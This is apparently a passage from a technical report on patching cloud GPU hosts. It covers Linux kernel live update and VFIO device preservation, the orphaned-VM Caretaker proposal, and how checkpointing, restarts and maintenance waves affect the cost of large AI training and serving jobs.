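| Network-card and offload-card firmware | Live patch, card reset or restart | Yes with the first two, but a card reset cuts its connections | Anything from no interruption to a power cycle | NVIDIA, Lenovo |
| Host GPU driver (vGPU only) | Reinstalls it on an empty host | No, unless it can move first | Host reboot | NVIDIA |
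| GPU firmware | Writes it, then restarts the server | No | Power cycle | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |
| NVLink switch firmware | Reboots the switch, or the server if the switch is on the GPU tray | In a rack, yes, but its GPUs lose links | Switch reboot, or a power cycle | NVIDIA, NVIDIA |

Live migration would help most with motherboard firmware updates, GPU firmware updates and complex kernel changes. It matters much less for small kernel fixes, including the ones that closed KVM escape flaws at Google and DigitalOcean in 2026.

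### Azure's driver deadline in 2026

Azure's NVadsA10_v5 VMs use vGPUs, so each guest's driver has to be compatible with Microsoft's driver on the host. In 2026 Microsoft planned to move these hosts to version 20 of NVIDIA's vGPU software. Workspot's *Azure/Nvidia GPU Driver Upgrade Required for Azure NVadsA10_v5 VMs* relayed Microsoft's notice to customers, who use these VMs as remote desktops. Anyone with a version 16 or 17 driver had to upgrade by June 15. VMs still on those drivers after Microsoft's update might show black screens or lose GPU acceleration.

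Microsoft's driver guide confirms the reason for the deadline. Microsoft applies NVIDIA's rule that a guest's driver can be at most one major version older than the host's, and warns that VMs with older drivers may fail when it updates its hosts. The guide's April 2026 edition said that these VMs did not yet support version 20, and it gave no deadline. The June 15 date comes from Workspot's account of Microsoft's notice.

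The compatibility rule also doesn't quite match Workspot's list. Taken literally, it would exclude version 18 drivers on a version 20 host, but Workspot lists version 18 as supported. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention version 19, so Microsoft may be counting only the versions it has used on Azure.

Workspot published its advisory on May 27, according to its *Customer Advisory* index, leaving customers 19 days to test and install a new driver. Windows users also had to restart their VMs because the graphics driver requires it. Microsoft had made a similar change two years earlier. Workspot told customers in *Upcoming Mandatory Azure NVIDIA GPU Driver Upgrade* that Azure would move the same type of host to version 17 after May 31, 2024, and would stop supporting guest drivers older than version 16.

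Customers who haven't updated can therefore delay a provider's move to a new major version, even if the provider has spare hosts and can migrate VMs. Security fixes that NVIDIA releases within a major version don't cause this delay.

### Google's firmware problem in 2020

Google began frequent maintenance on its GPU VMs with SSDs in August 2020 because of a hardware problem. This disrupted customers because Google had to stop the VMs, whereas it could have moved most ordinary VMs instead.

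On November 10, about three months after the problem began, Google Cloud said it expected to finish rolling out a firmware fix the following week. The next day it said it believed only a very small number of projects were affected, and that it would post no further updates. It never publicly announced that the fix had worked, or said which component's firmware was at fault. The V100 machines were unaffected, so the problem was not common to all its GPU hosts. If the firmware belonged to a GPU or a motherboard, installing the fix would probably have required stopping each host once more.

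Postponing firmware updates can also cause failures. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* describes a fix for GPUs that could hang after running for more than 60 days. Google spaces planned maintenance on its largest AI machines at least 90 days apart. On hosts with this fault, a GPU could hang before the next planned stop, and the customer would lose any work since the last checkpoint. A provider that knew about the fault would have good reason to stop the VM early.

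## Replacing the hypervisor while the GPU machine stays on its host

Live update replaces the host's kernel, including the hypervisor, while its VMs stay on it. The VMs pause during the switch and then continue with the same memory and devices. The provider doesn't have to copy the GPU's state, find a second GPU of the same model or keep a spare host free, so live update avoids most of the obstacles to migrating a GPU VM.

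Providers typically live-migrate VMs away before updating a host's kernel, but this isn't feasible for VMs that rely on GPUs or for language-model training clusters spread over many hosts, according to *Preserving VFIO PCI Devices During Kernel Live Updates* (Vipin, 2025). Google's engineers are building kernel live update for this reason. Li (2025), also from Google, calls GPUs a big use case for the project in *PCI liveupdate subsystem and PCI device*.

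In the earlier example, a training job runs on 1,024 GPUs in 128 VMs. Suppose a live update pauses each VM for 10 seconds. Azure's version usually pauses VMs without GPUs for less time than that. If the provider updates all 128 hosts together, the job loses 10 seconds, or about three GPU-hours, and the provider needs none of the 128 spare hosts that live migration would require. But updating every host at once is risky because a faulty new kernel would affect the whole job. Updating them one at a time would delay the job by about 21 minutes in total.

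### How the host changes kernels

Since version 2.6.13, Linux has had a feature called kexec, which lets a running kernel start another one directly, skipping the host's boot firmware and its slow hardware checks. Ordinary kexec is still a reboot that resets the devices and doesn't preserve the state of running programs. Live update adds two components that carry this state over to the new kernel.

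Kexec Handover, added in Linux 6.16, preserves chosen regions of physical memory and gives the new kernel a description of them. To avoid overwriting those regions before it has read the description, the new kernel starts by using only "scratch" memory, which the old kernel has kept free of preserved data.

The Live Update Orchestrator, which arrived in Linux 6.19, controls which resources are preserved and at which stage. Linux represents resources such as a guest's memory or a passed-through device as open files. Each type of file needs a handler, which is kernel code that can save and restore it. A management program on the host, called the agent, groups a VM's files into a session.

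Tatashin (2025), in *Live Update Orchestrator*, describes the sequence:

1. While the VM is still running, the agent loads the new kernel into memory and creates a session. The VM's hypervisor program, such as QEMU, adds the VM's memory and devices to it. The handlers do most of their saving now, to keep the pause short.
2. The hypervisor program suspends the VM's virtual processors and exits. The pause begins here.
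3. The agent triggers kexec, and each handler saves any final changes.
4. The old kernel shuts down and jumps to the new one. Passed-through devices are supposed to keep working throughout.
5. The new kernel boots and reads the preserved records. The agent reopens the sessions and passes them to a new copy of the hypervisor program, which retrieves the VM's memory and devices.
6. The hypervisor program resumes the virtual processors, which ends the pause, and closes the session.

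Unlike kernel livepatching, this can also update the hypervisor program itself, because the copy that starts in step 5 can be a newer version.

A failure before the jump is harmless. If a handler fails in step 3, Linux undoes the work of the others and cancels the update, according to Tatashin's kernel documentation, *Live Update Orchestrator*. After the jump, the old kernel is gone, so the host can't return to it. In live migration, by contrast, the VM can resume on the old host until the new one has a complete copy.

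Some failures after the jump to the new kernel require it to crash deliberately. If it cannot restore its records of the PCI devices, continuing to run could let those devices corrupt memory, as Tatashin (2026) explains in *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from July 27, 2026*. The crash would end every VM on the host.

The two kernels also have to support the same version of the saved data's format, because the kernel documentation guarantees compatibility only in that case. The documentation describes version 1 of the session format, and a change for Linux 7.2 raised the version to 4. A provider moving between distant kernel versions might therefore have to reboot the host instead. An urgent security fix usually changes little code and should rarely affect the format, but the provider still has to test each pair of kernels. The developers planned to discuss a method for such tests, according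 to *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from February 23, 2026* (2026).

### Keeping the GPU running through the switch

*Supporting Live Update in VFIO* (Matlack, Hilke and Sharma, 2025) sets three goals for passed-through devices: the host must not reset them, they must be able to continue DMA, and the guest should not have to cooperate. To the guest, the update should look as if its processors had simply paused for some seconds.

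A reset would erase the GPU's memory. DMA has to continue while the processors are paused because the GPU may be partway through a job and the network card may receive data at any time. The GPU can finish the work already in its queues, then wait for the guest to send more.

The GPU uses the guest's addresses when it writes to the VM's memory, and the IOMMU translates them with page tables stored in the host's memory. If the new kernel reused the page tables' memory for something else, the GPU's writes could go to any physical address. Khawaja's *Live Update IOMMU Preservation* proposes keeping both the page tables and the records that link each device to its tables. The new kernel restores them as it boots.

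The restored tables are temporary. After the switch, the hypervisor program builds new ones and has the kernel swap them in. The device may be writing during the swap, so it must always have a valid translation. Khawaja lists this kind of swap for Intel's IOMMU as ongoing or future work, along with support for Arm's equivalent.

The IOMMU identifies a device by its bus, device and function numbers, and Linux can assign new bus numbers when it boots. If a GPU's bus number changed while it was running, the GPU could lose access to its memory, or the IOMMU could translate its writes with another device's tables. To prevent this, the new kernel must keep the old bus numbers, even if an administrator has configured it to assign new ones. The kernel can then also use these numbers to match each device with its saved state.

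**Interrupts.** A device interrupts a processor to report, for example, that it has finished a task. If a GPU does this after the old kernel stops and before the new one takes over, no software is ready to handle the interrupt. The guest might then wait indefinitely for a result that has already arrived.

Matlack and colleagues propose that the hypervisor program turn off the device's interrupts before the jump and send interrupts to the guest afterwards. Linux would refuse to start the update if any were still on. Since the host can't determine which interrupts the device would have raised, it would send every interrupt the guest had configured. Developers at the KVM Forum conference warned that this has side effects for Windows guests, according to *[Hypervisor Live Update] Notes from September 22, 2025* (2025). An alternative is to record the interrupts in a data structure the processor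 already uses to deliver them to guests.

A booting kernel normally looks for a driver for every device it finds, and the driver then initialises the device, which could disrupt a GPU that is already running. If the kernel has a built-in driver for that GPU model, the driver may also claim the GPU before VFIO does. Li says the code that detects and initialises devices needs heavy modification. In December 2025 the developers were still debating whether the kernel should reject the wrong driver or leave the choice to software on the host.

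Peer-to-peer DMA lets one device write directly to another's memory, through a range of addresses that the kernel assigns. If the new kernel moved or resized that range, the writes could go to the wrong place. Matlack (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/12] PCI*, leaves this problem for a later set of patches. NVLink traffic between GPUs doesn't use PCI, so it doesn't need those patches, but a multi-machine training job that sends data directly from GPUs to network cards would.

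### What Linux supports so far

Mainline Linux can preserve a guest's memory during a live update, but there is no sign that it can yet keep a passed-through GPU running. KernelNewbies lists the Live Update Orchestrator as a prominent feature of Linux 6.19, released in February 2026. That release can preserve memfds, files that exist only in memory and can hold a guest's memory.

Developers have since made the orchestrator more suitable for large hosts. In June, Rapoport (2026), in *[GIT PULL] liveupdate* submitted changes for Linux 7.2 that removed fixed limits on the number of sessions and files, as the *History log of /linux/kernel/liveupdate/Makefile* records. The accompanying tests preserved 2,000 sessions. Changes for Linux 7.3 fixed a problem with gigantic memory pages, which can be useful for large VMs. Kexec Handover could not reserve its scratch memory if these pages took up half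 the host's memory or more.

Work on passed-through devices is much less advanced. Matlack (2025) posted a set of patches in November, and the fourth version, *[PATCH v4 00/16] vfio/pci*, preserves only the file descriptor (the hypervisor program's handle for the device's open file). It does not preserve the device's state or keep the device running.

Sharma (2026), in *[PATCH v5 00/20] vfio/pci*, posted the fifth version of the patches on July 14. The patches still reset the device and turn off its ability to start DMA just before kexec, so a GPU VM would keep its ordinary memory but lose everything on the GPU. The developers intend both steps as a temporary safeguard until the kernel can handle a running device.

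Sharma divides the work into five phases. The posted patches cover only the first:

1. Preserve a device across the update without changing its bus, device and function numbers.
2. Preserve it without a reset.
3. Let it continue DMA without an IOMMU.
4. Let it continue DMA with an IOMMU.
5. Do the same for virtual functions.

A cloud provider would need phase 4 for whole passed-through GPUs, because the IOMMU confines a GPU to its own VM's memory. The provider would also need phase 5 if the VM's network cards are virtual functions.

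The early patches for phase 1 date from October 2025, so that phase alone had taken nine months by version 5. The later phases won't necessarily take as long, because other developers are working on the PCI and IOMMU parts at the same time. For example, Matlack's PCI patches already leave DMA on for preserved devices. Matlack tested them in a VM and on an Intel server with eight data-moving accelerators and one solid-state drive, but not with a GPU.

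| Part | What it preserves or adds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Kexec Handover | Chosen regions of memory | In Linux since 6.16 |
| Live Update Orchestrator | Sessions and memfds | In Linux since 6.19 |
| PCI patches | Bus numbers, traffic routing and DMA permission | Version 8 posted July 28, 2026; no confirmation of a merge |
| VFIO patches, phase 1 | The device's file, but not its running state | Version 5 posted July 14, 2026; version 6 in preparation that month |
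| IOMMU patches | Address translations | Version 4 in preparation in late July 2026 |
| VFIO phases 2 to 4 | A running device with continuous DMA | Planned |
| Virtual functions and transfers between devices | The remaining connections of many AI VMs | Planned |
| Confidential VMs | Encrypted guests | Listed as future work in December 2025 |

Matlack proposed merging the PCI patches through the live update developers' own kernel branch, which still required the PCI maintainer's approval. It is unclear whether that has happened. *Live Update MC* (2026), the Linux Plumbers Conference programme for a session in Prague on October 6, listed VFIO, IOMMU and PCI support among the problems to discuss and described support in the main version of Linux as "still in its infancy".

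The programme included a talk by Sharma (2026), *VFIO Live Update Road to Continuous DMA*, on version 5 of the VFIO patches, concerns about them and the order of the later phases. According to public sources as of December 2026, live update of a GPU host is still planned, with some of the supporting work in place.

### What providers may already run themselves

Cloud providers can modify Linux or write their own hypervisors, so they aren't limited to what the public kernel supports. According to the September 2025 call notes, Vipin, a Google engineer, explained an internal approach to preserving interrupts, so Google seems to have private code for at least part of the problem. Its customer documentation still says that GPU VMs must stop for host maintenance, so any private code evidently doesn't avoid those stops.

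Two older systems show that live update works at scale. *Fast and Scalable VMM Live Upgrade in Large Cloud Infrastructure* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes Alibaba's Orthus, which loads a second copy of KVM alongside the first, then transfers each VM to the new KVM and a new QEMU on the same host. Alibaba reported pauses more than 90% shorter than those of live migration, and Orthus could hand over passed-through devices without losing DMA operations in progress.

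Orthus avoids some of the hardest problems by replacing only KVM and QEMU. The rest of the host kernel keeps running, so the bus numbers don't change and the kernel doesn't have to detect the devices again. But Orthus cannot fix a flaw elsewhere in the kernel.

Microsoft's 2021 paper on zero-day patching in the public cloud describes VM-PHU (virtual machine preserving host updates), which can replace more of the host's software. Azure's memory-preserving updates are of this kind, but Azure excludes its N-series GPU VMs from them, despite years of experience with live update.

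AWS comes closest to claiming a solution with its Nitro hypervisor, but without a statement from AWS about GPU VMs, it is unclear whether anyone already updates the hypervisor while GPU VMs are running on it.

### Live update or live migration

Some devices could eventually support both live migration and live update, and the developers have discussed whether Linux should allow that from the start. Live migration relies on device-specific VFIO drivers, mostly for virtual functions, but the first live update patches support VFIO's standard driver. In early 2026 one developer pointed out that users of the device-specific drivers might have to give up live migration to get live update.

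NVIDIA's Jason Gunthorpe did not think this was a reason to change the plan. Gunthorpe (2026), in *PCI*, replied on March 1 that live migration of VFIO devices had become a "valuable but niche feature", that live update was a different niche feature, and that making the two mutually exclusive at first was fine. Gunthorpe expected people to eventually want both on the same host, but said that combining them would raise more hard problems.

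Matlack argued that live update is most useful where live migration is impractical and a host upgrade would otherwise mean shutting down the VMs. Gunthorpe agreed, and thought adding a new capability was more important than improving an existing one.

The restriction doesn't matter for a GPU passed through whole, because it can't migrate anyway. It matters more for network cards and for GPUs like Intel's, whose migration driver works with virtual functions. Virtual functions are also in the last of Sharma's five phases, so the GPUs with the best support for migration in Linux may be among the last to get live update. If a provider with such hardware had to choose between live update and live migration, choosing live update would also mean losing a way to empty a host for repairs.

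### Orphaned VMs

Even a successful live update pauses the guest's processors while the new kernel boots. The GPU then runs out of work, and in a training job the other machines soon have to wait. Tatashin (2026), in *[RFC] proposal* suggests keeping the virtual processors running through the switch. Tatashin calls a VM in this state an "orphaned VM" because it runs for a time with no host operating system and no hypervisor program.

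A small program called the Caretaker would make this possible. A guest normally runs directly on the physical processor until it needs the hypervisor's help. The processor then stops running the guest and jumps to the hypervisor (a VM exit). Under the proposal, the processor would jump to the Caretaker instead.

In normal operation, the Caretaker passes most exits to KVM. Before the update, the old kernel releases the processor cores that run the VM and leaves them under the Caretaker's control. The new kernel boots on other cores and skips the VM's, so it doesn't reset them. Once the new kernel is ready, it takes back control of the VM, and the Caretaker resumes passing exits to KVM.

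While the host has no kernel, the Caretaker can handle only simple exits. It can halt the core until the next interrupt when the guest is idle, set timers, and report the processor's features from a prepared list. If the guest needs anything more complicated, such as memory that the hypervisor hasn't yet mapped, that virtual processor waits for the new kernel. The length of the interruption therefore depends on what the guest does. *Orphaned VMs* (Yadav and Sahu, 2026) is a proposal for a conference talk on which exits the Caretaker can handle.

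GPU VMs suit this design in one respect. The hypervisor program has to pause the devices it emulates, so the guest must rely on passed-through devices until it resumes them. An AI VM already does most of its work through passed-through devices and could in principle keep sending jobs to its GPUs. However, the GPU also has to survive the change of kernel, which depends on the unfinished VFIO work.

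Interrupts are harder to handle than in an ordinary live update because the guest is still running and needs to receive them. The Caretaker has no record of which guest interrupt corresponds to which device. Tatashin suggests using processor features that deliver device interrupts directly to the guest, or giving the Caretaker a copy of KVM's routing tables. The guest's clock could also jump when the new kernel takes over, unless the old kernel passes on its exact timekeeping state.

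The Caretaker would also create a new security risk, because the hypervisor program supplies it but it runs with the processor's highest privileges. An attacker who had taken over that program could try to install a malicious Caretaker and gain control of the host. Tatashin proposes that the kernel load the Caretaker file itself and, on hosts with Secure Boot, reject any version without a trusted signature. A provider could replace a flawed Caretaker while the VM was running normally, without another live update.

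The idea is at an early stage. In July 2026, Tatashin showed other developers a prototype using a small hypervisor program on a simulated Intel processor. *In-Kernel Caretaker for Orphaned VMs* (Tatashin, 2026) is a later proposal for a talk on a version built into the kernel.

### What live update cannot fix

Live update changes the host's software but doesn't update most of its firmware. A new BIOS doesn't take effect because kexec skips the boot firmware. New GPU firmware generally needs a reset or a power cycle, which live update is designed to avoid. In an abstract for the Prague session, Microsoft engineers noted that firmware updates need a deeper reboot than kexec provides, and that bugs in some hardware make kexec unreliable.

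Processor microcode is a partial exception because Linux can load it early in the new kernel's boot. But an update that removes a processor feature could still cause faults in the guest, and the cores running an orphaned VM don't go through that boot.

Live update also cannot reliably remove an attacker who already controls the host, because the new kernel relies on records that the old one prepared, and a compromised kernel could alter them. A provider that suspects a break-in would have to stop the VMs and restart the host from a trusted state.

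Fixing a flaw in GPU firmware would still require stopping the virtual machine, even if live update worked perfectly. The provider could install the kernel fixes at once and leave the firmware fix until the next planned maintenance, but the host would run with the flaw until then.

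## What a stop costs AI developers and how they absorb it

Providers still have to stop GPU VMs for many patches. Stopping a VM that is part of a training job usually halts the whole job, but if the VM serves a model to users, other copies of the model can take over its traffic.

### Why one host can halt a whole training job

Large training jobs are usually synchronous, meaning the GPUs must combine their gradients, which determine how the model's weights should change, before any of them can start the next step. If a host stops, the others wait for data that will never arrive.

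The job can't continue without the missing host, because developers split a large model across many hosts and the missing one may have held some of its layers. The communication software also typically needs a complete list of participants at start-up and can't change it later, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The developer therefore has to replace the host, restart the job on every host and reload the last checkpoint. Smaller jobs have the same problem. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, where the failure of one GPU meant restarting the entire job.

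### Work lost since the last checkpoint

After an unexpected failure, a job makes no progress while it restarts, and then it has to redo the work it did since its last checkpoint. All its GPUs are idle or repeating work during this time, so each lost minute on a 16,000-GPU job wastes 267 GPU-hours.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work to redo, but each save can hold up training. Let T be the time between checkpoints, S the time that each save holds up training, F the average time between failures and R the restart time. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give the time lost per failure as

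(F/T) × S + T/2 + R

The first term is the total time spent on saves between one failure and the next. The second is the work to redo, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best spacing:

T = √(2FS)

Young published this formula in 1974. Daly's later version replaces F with F plus the recovery time, and *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives both. The two versions of the Young–Daly formula give nearly the same result when the time between failures is much longer than the recovery time.

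Meta's training run for Llama 3 was interrupted every 2.78 hours on average. If each save paused training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be about 13 minutes, and an average failure would force the run to repeat 6.5 minutes of work. If each save paused training for 1 second, the interval would fall to 2.4 minutes and the repeated work to 1.2 minutes.

Developers have greatly reduced how much saving checkpoints slows training. ByteDance's system copies each GPU's state to another machine's memory while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can save a checkpoint at every step and slow training by less than 1%. Google Cloud says that keeping checkpoints in the cluster's memory as well as in network storage increased useful training time by 6.59% on a job with 35,000 TPU chips.

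### Restart time

When saves are cheap, the restart accounts for most of the loss. Lao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *TrainMover*, obtained this breakdown for training jobs on 8,192 GPUs from one of the largest cloud providers:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 min |
| Find replacement hosts and prepare them | 1.50 min |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 min |
| Reconnect the GPUs to each other | 1.09 min |
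| Warm up (allocate memory, compile GPU programs, start loading data) | 1.80 min |
| Total | 6.47 min |

Larger jobs take longer to recover from a stop. In Meta's tests, reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes at the larger size, even with Meta's efforts to shorten it. Salpekar and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat such large tests, so the exact times are uncertain. Before ByteDance improved its system, its restarts on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes.

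### Why a planned stop costs less than a failure

With notice of a stop, the developer can save a checkpoint just before it, so the job has no work to redo. In the example with 30-second saves and a 10-minute restart, the developer loses 16.5 minutes to a failure and 10.5 minutes to a planned stop.

A planned stop also avoids the search for a fault. Wan and colleagues found that ByteDance typically needed about a minute to detect a failure with a clear error message, and another 2 to 15 minutes to locate the faulty machine. Less obvious faults took much longer: engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one job that had silently frozen, and more than eight hours testing to find GPUs that were producing wrong results.

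*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives some evidence that saving before a stop helps. An early training job lost a lot of progress when it went back to old checkpoints. A month later, a job training a 123-billion-parameter model lost less after its developers added a way to save current results before ending the job. They began saving checkpoints more often at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

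Saving on demand can be slow, though. In a small test by Lao and colleagues, saving and restarting took about 400 seconds for a model with 39 billion parameters. A developer whose saves are slow could instead stop just after a scheduled checkpoint.

### Patching 2,000 hosts

Suppose a training job uses 2,000 hosts with eight GPUs each, and the provider must take every host out of service to install a patch. Suppose also that each restart halts the job for 15 minutes, somewhat longer than the published figures. The total time lost depends almost entirely on how the provider groups the hosts.

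Lao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 GPUs cost $1.44 million a day, or $60,000 an hour, at AWS's public prices. The table uses that rate for the halted job and leaves out the cost of spare hosts. For the grouped stop, the assumed firmware update takes 80 minutes, about as long as NVIDIA's DGX B200 needs if the operator updates its two trays one after the other.

| Approach | Restarts | Time the job is halted | Cost of halted GPUs |
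|---|---|---|---|
| One host at a time, with a spare to replace it | 2,000 | 500 hours | $30 million |
| 20 waves of 100 hosts, with 100 spares | 20 | 5 hours | $300,000 |
| All hosts together | 1 | 80 minutes, plus 15 to restart | $95,000 |

Servicing the hosts one at a time would halt training for almost 21 days. Without a spare host, the halt would be longer, because the job would also wait for each update to finish.

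Maintaining hosts in waves shifts the 80 minutes of downtime to the spare hosts. Each of the 2,000 hosts is out of service for 80 minutes under either approach, but with waves, 100 hosts are always idle or under maintenance, and the job restarts 19 more times. If the spares could otherwise have done useful work, the grouped stop wastes fewer GPU-hours, however long the maintenance takes.

Waves make more sense when the developer already keeps spare hosts for hardware failures, because using them adds no cost. Waves also halt the job for less time than a grouped stop if the maintenance takes more than 4 hours and 45 minutes. They are safer too, because a faulty update reaches only 100 hosts before someone notices.

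Having 100 spares for 2,000 hosts is realistic for some operators. According to Lao and colleagues, Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve, and the K2 developers kept four spare hosts alongside the 60 they trained on. ByteDance keeps far fewer. It estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and holds enough spares to cover 99% of cases, or four for a job on 1,024 machines. Four spares are enough for random failures, but patching every machine four at a time would take 256 waves and, at 15 minutes per restart, halt training for 64 hours.

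### Meta's maintenance trains

Meta services its own GPU clusters using "maintenance trains", which repeatedly work through all its hosts (Meta, 2024). Each train takes a small group of hosts out of production, applies every update that is due, and returns the group before moving on to the next. Meta guarantees that a train will visit every host within a set time and that only one group per train is out of production at a time.

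The company and its AI teams chose the group size together. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions to training jobs but require more spare capacity. Because interruptions are so expensive for AI jobs, finding the best balance between the two significantly reduced the cost of maintenance.

Meta decided against updating a whole cluster in one maintenance window because that was too risky and impractical at its scale. At the time, it was updating 50 components and performing thousands of disruptive tasks on AI hosts every day. Because hosts were not all updated at once, those in the same job could run different versions of low-level software for a while, which required careful testing. Each job still used one version of the CUDA library throughout.

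The trains stop automatically if Meta runs out of the spare capacity it has set aside for maintenance or failures. Meta can run "emergency trains" for urgent fixes.

### Maintenance compared with hardware failures

Reports from Meta, ByteDance and Google show how much training time large jobs lose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of Meta's training run on 16,384 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues cover a later Meta job on about 32,000. The ByteDance job ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), from Google's Gemini Team, covers a run on several 8,960-chip groups of TPUs in more than one data centre.

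| Training run | Share of time spent training | Interruptions for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Over 90% | 47 planned stops and 32 unplanned ones, out of 466 interruptions |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 95–97% | 42 of 678 unexpected interruptions |
| Wan and colleagues | Up to 97% | No such category |
| *Gemini 2.5* | 93.4% | Not reported separately |

Hardware problems cause far more interruptions than maintenance. In the Llama 3 run, Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That figure includes the 32 unplanned maintenance stops, so some of those stops were probably for repairs rather than patches. The 47 planned stops also include changes that Meta's staff made to the job's settings or data. Patching therefore accounted for at most 79 of the 466 interruptions, or 17%, and probably less.

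Meta's paper says that maintenance such as firmware and Linux kernel upgrades interrupted training at least once a day, which would mean at least 54 stops in 54 days. But it reports only 47 planned stops, so Meta may also be counting some of the unplanned ones.

Meta lost less than 10% of the 54 days, or under 130 hours, to all 466 interruptions, an average of less than 17 minutes each. As a rough estimate, the 79 maintenance stops accounted for up to 22 hours, or 1.7% of the run, if each took as much time as the average interruption.

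Developers also interrupt their own jobs. Of the incidents ByteDance listed across 778,135 training jobs over three months, 17.3% were manual restarts to change the code or data. ByteDance delays less urgent changes until the next failure stops the job, or for 24 hours by default if nothing fails. A developer could do the same with patches for its own hosts, but a cloud customer can't delay the provider's maintenance this way.

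All these companies ran the jobs on hosts they operate themselves, so they could fit maintenance around training. Customers who rent GPUs have less control. If a provider stopped each of a job's 2,000 hosts once every 90 days at unrelated times, the job would halt about 22 times a day. The Llama 3 run used about as many hosts and had fewer than nine interruptions a day from all causes. Maintenance can therefore cause more lost training time than hardware failure if the provider doesn't group the stops.

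Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 7,200 in 90 days. Stopping all 12,500 hosts together once in that time would add only one interruption. Stopping them separately would add 12,500, more than doubling the total.

### Training through an interruption

A synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time training if it failed every 18 minutes and took 10 minutes to recover. Developers of the largest models therefore need ways to keep most of the job running when part of it stops. The same methods can reduce the training time lost to maintenance.

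Meta's method divides the job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. The replicas train on different data and combine their gradients after each step. If a host fails, only its replica stops, and it later copies the current state from the others and rejoins. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the halt after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Meta found no significant effect on the quality of the finished model, but it tested this on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to larger jobs.

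A provider could use the same arrangement for maintenance by servicing one replica at a time. A job with 20 replicas would continue on the other 19 at about 95% of its normal speed. The hosts would be out of service for as long as before, but the other replicas would no longer have to wait for them.

Google did something similar for Gemini 2.5. When a hardware failure affected one slice (a group of TPU chips that work together), the system continued with the remaining slices at about 97% of normal throughput. Failures interrupted the run several times an hour, and each delayed it by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more if the job had to wait for replacement machines. Google spent about 3% of the run on these reconfigurations and another 3% on rare cases where the method failed. An earlier, smaller run for Gemini 1.0 scored 97% on a similar measure, according to *Google's Training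 Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

This method should suit planned maintenance on TPUs well. All the VMs in a slice have the same maintenance schedule, according to Google Cloud's *Understand how to do host maintenance on GKE*, so Google stops a whole slice, which is the unit the job can do without. Google's customers can also use the method, which Google calls elastic training. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* list support for it in a product that became generally available in March 2026. The failed slice still has to wait for a replacement machine, which takes up most of the recovery time, according to Google's *What happens when one machine dies*.

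TrainMover, from researchers at Alibaba and Harvard, uses the advance notice of planned maintenance to prepare a replacement host while the job keeps running. The new host runs a practice training step with recorded data, so that it has already compiled its programs and allocated its memory. TrainMover then pauses the job, copies the current state directly from the old host and switches the connections over.

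The pause stayed below 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, compared with nearly 300 seconds for an ordinary restart. In smaller tests, replacing up to a third of the machines at once took at most about 6 seconds. If a 20-second pause were possible on 16,000 GPUs, patching the 2,000 hosts in 20 waves would halt training for under 7 minutes instead of 5 hours. Lao and colleagues expect the pause to depend little on the size of the job, but they did not test one on 16,000 GPUs.

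For training jobs, TrainMover provides much of the benefit of live migration without the GPU vendor's help, but the customer has to run modified software and have spare hosts available.

### Taking a model server out of use

Before a host goes out of service, the operator drains the copy of the model (the replica) running on it. The operator stops sending the replica new requests, lets it finish those in progress and then shuts it down.

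Denneman's estimate of 4 to 10 minutes for shutting down and reloading a model is for one with 70 billion parameters and three replicas. It breaks down as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Begin shutting down one replica | 30–60 seconds |
| Redirect new requests to the other two | Immediate |
| Finish requests in progress | Varies |
| Unload the model from GPU memory | 10–20 seconds |
| Service the host | Varies |
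| Load the model again | 2–5 minutes |
| Warm it up | 1–3 minutes |
| Return the replica to service | 30–60 seconds |

This is one practitioner's estimate, and it leaves out the maintenance itself and the wait for requests in progress to finish. An 80-minute firmware update would take far longer than all the other steps combined. The restarted replica has lost its KV cache, so it may respond more slowly at first to users with long conversations.

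Users notice little when one replica stops if the others can handle its traffic. In a service with three replicas, the other two must each take on 50% more work, so none can normally run above 67% of its capacity. With 50 replicas, the limit is 98%. Large services therefore need proportionally much less spare capacity than small ones, and both can reduce the amount they need by scheduling maintenance for quiet hours.

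A large service still needs time to patch all its hosts. If each replica takes 90 minutes, including draining and reloading, patching 50 replicas one at a time would take 75 hours. Patching five at a time would reduce this to 15 hours, but 10% of the service's capacity would be unavailable throughout. If a model is too large for one host, the operator should patch all of a replica's hosts together, because stopping any one of them takes the whole replica out of use.

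### Scheduling work around maintenance

Google offers customers several tools for this through Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service that runs programs on a group of VMs called nodes. When Google plans maintenance on a host, GKE labels the node with the start time. According to Google Cloud's *Manage AI-optimized GKE clusters*, a customer can start the maintenance early. The customer can also tell GKE to place a new job only on nodes with no planned maintenance, or on nodes whose maintenance starts after a certain date.

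For a two-week training job, the customer could exclude every node with maintenance due in the next 15 days. This works only if enough other nodes are free. It also can't account for urgent maintenance that Google hasn't announced yet.

When Google stops a VM for maintenance, GKE terminates the programs running on it. GKE tries to restart those that belong to a larger job, but they resume where they left off only if the customer's software has saved a checkpoint.

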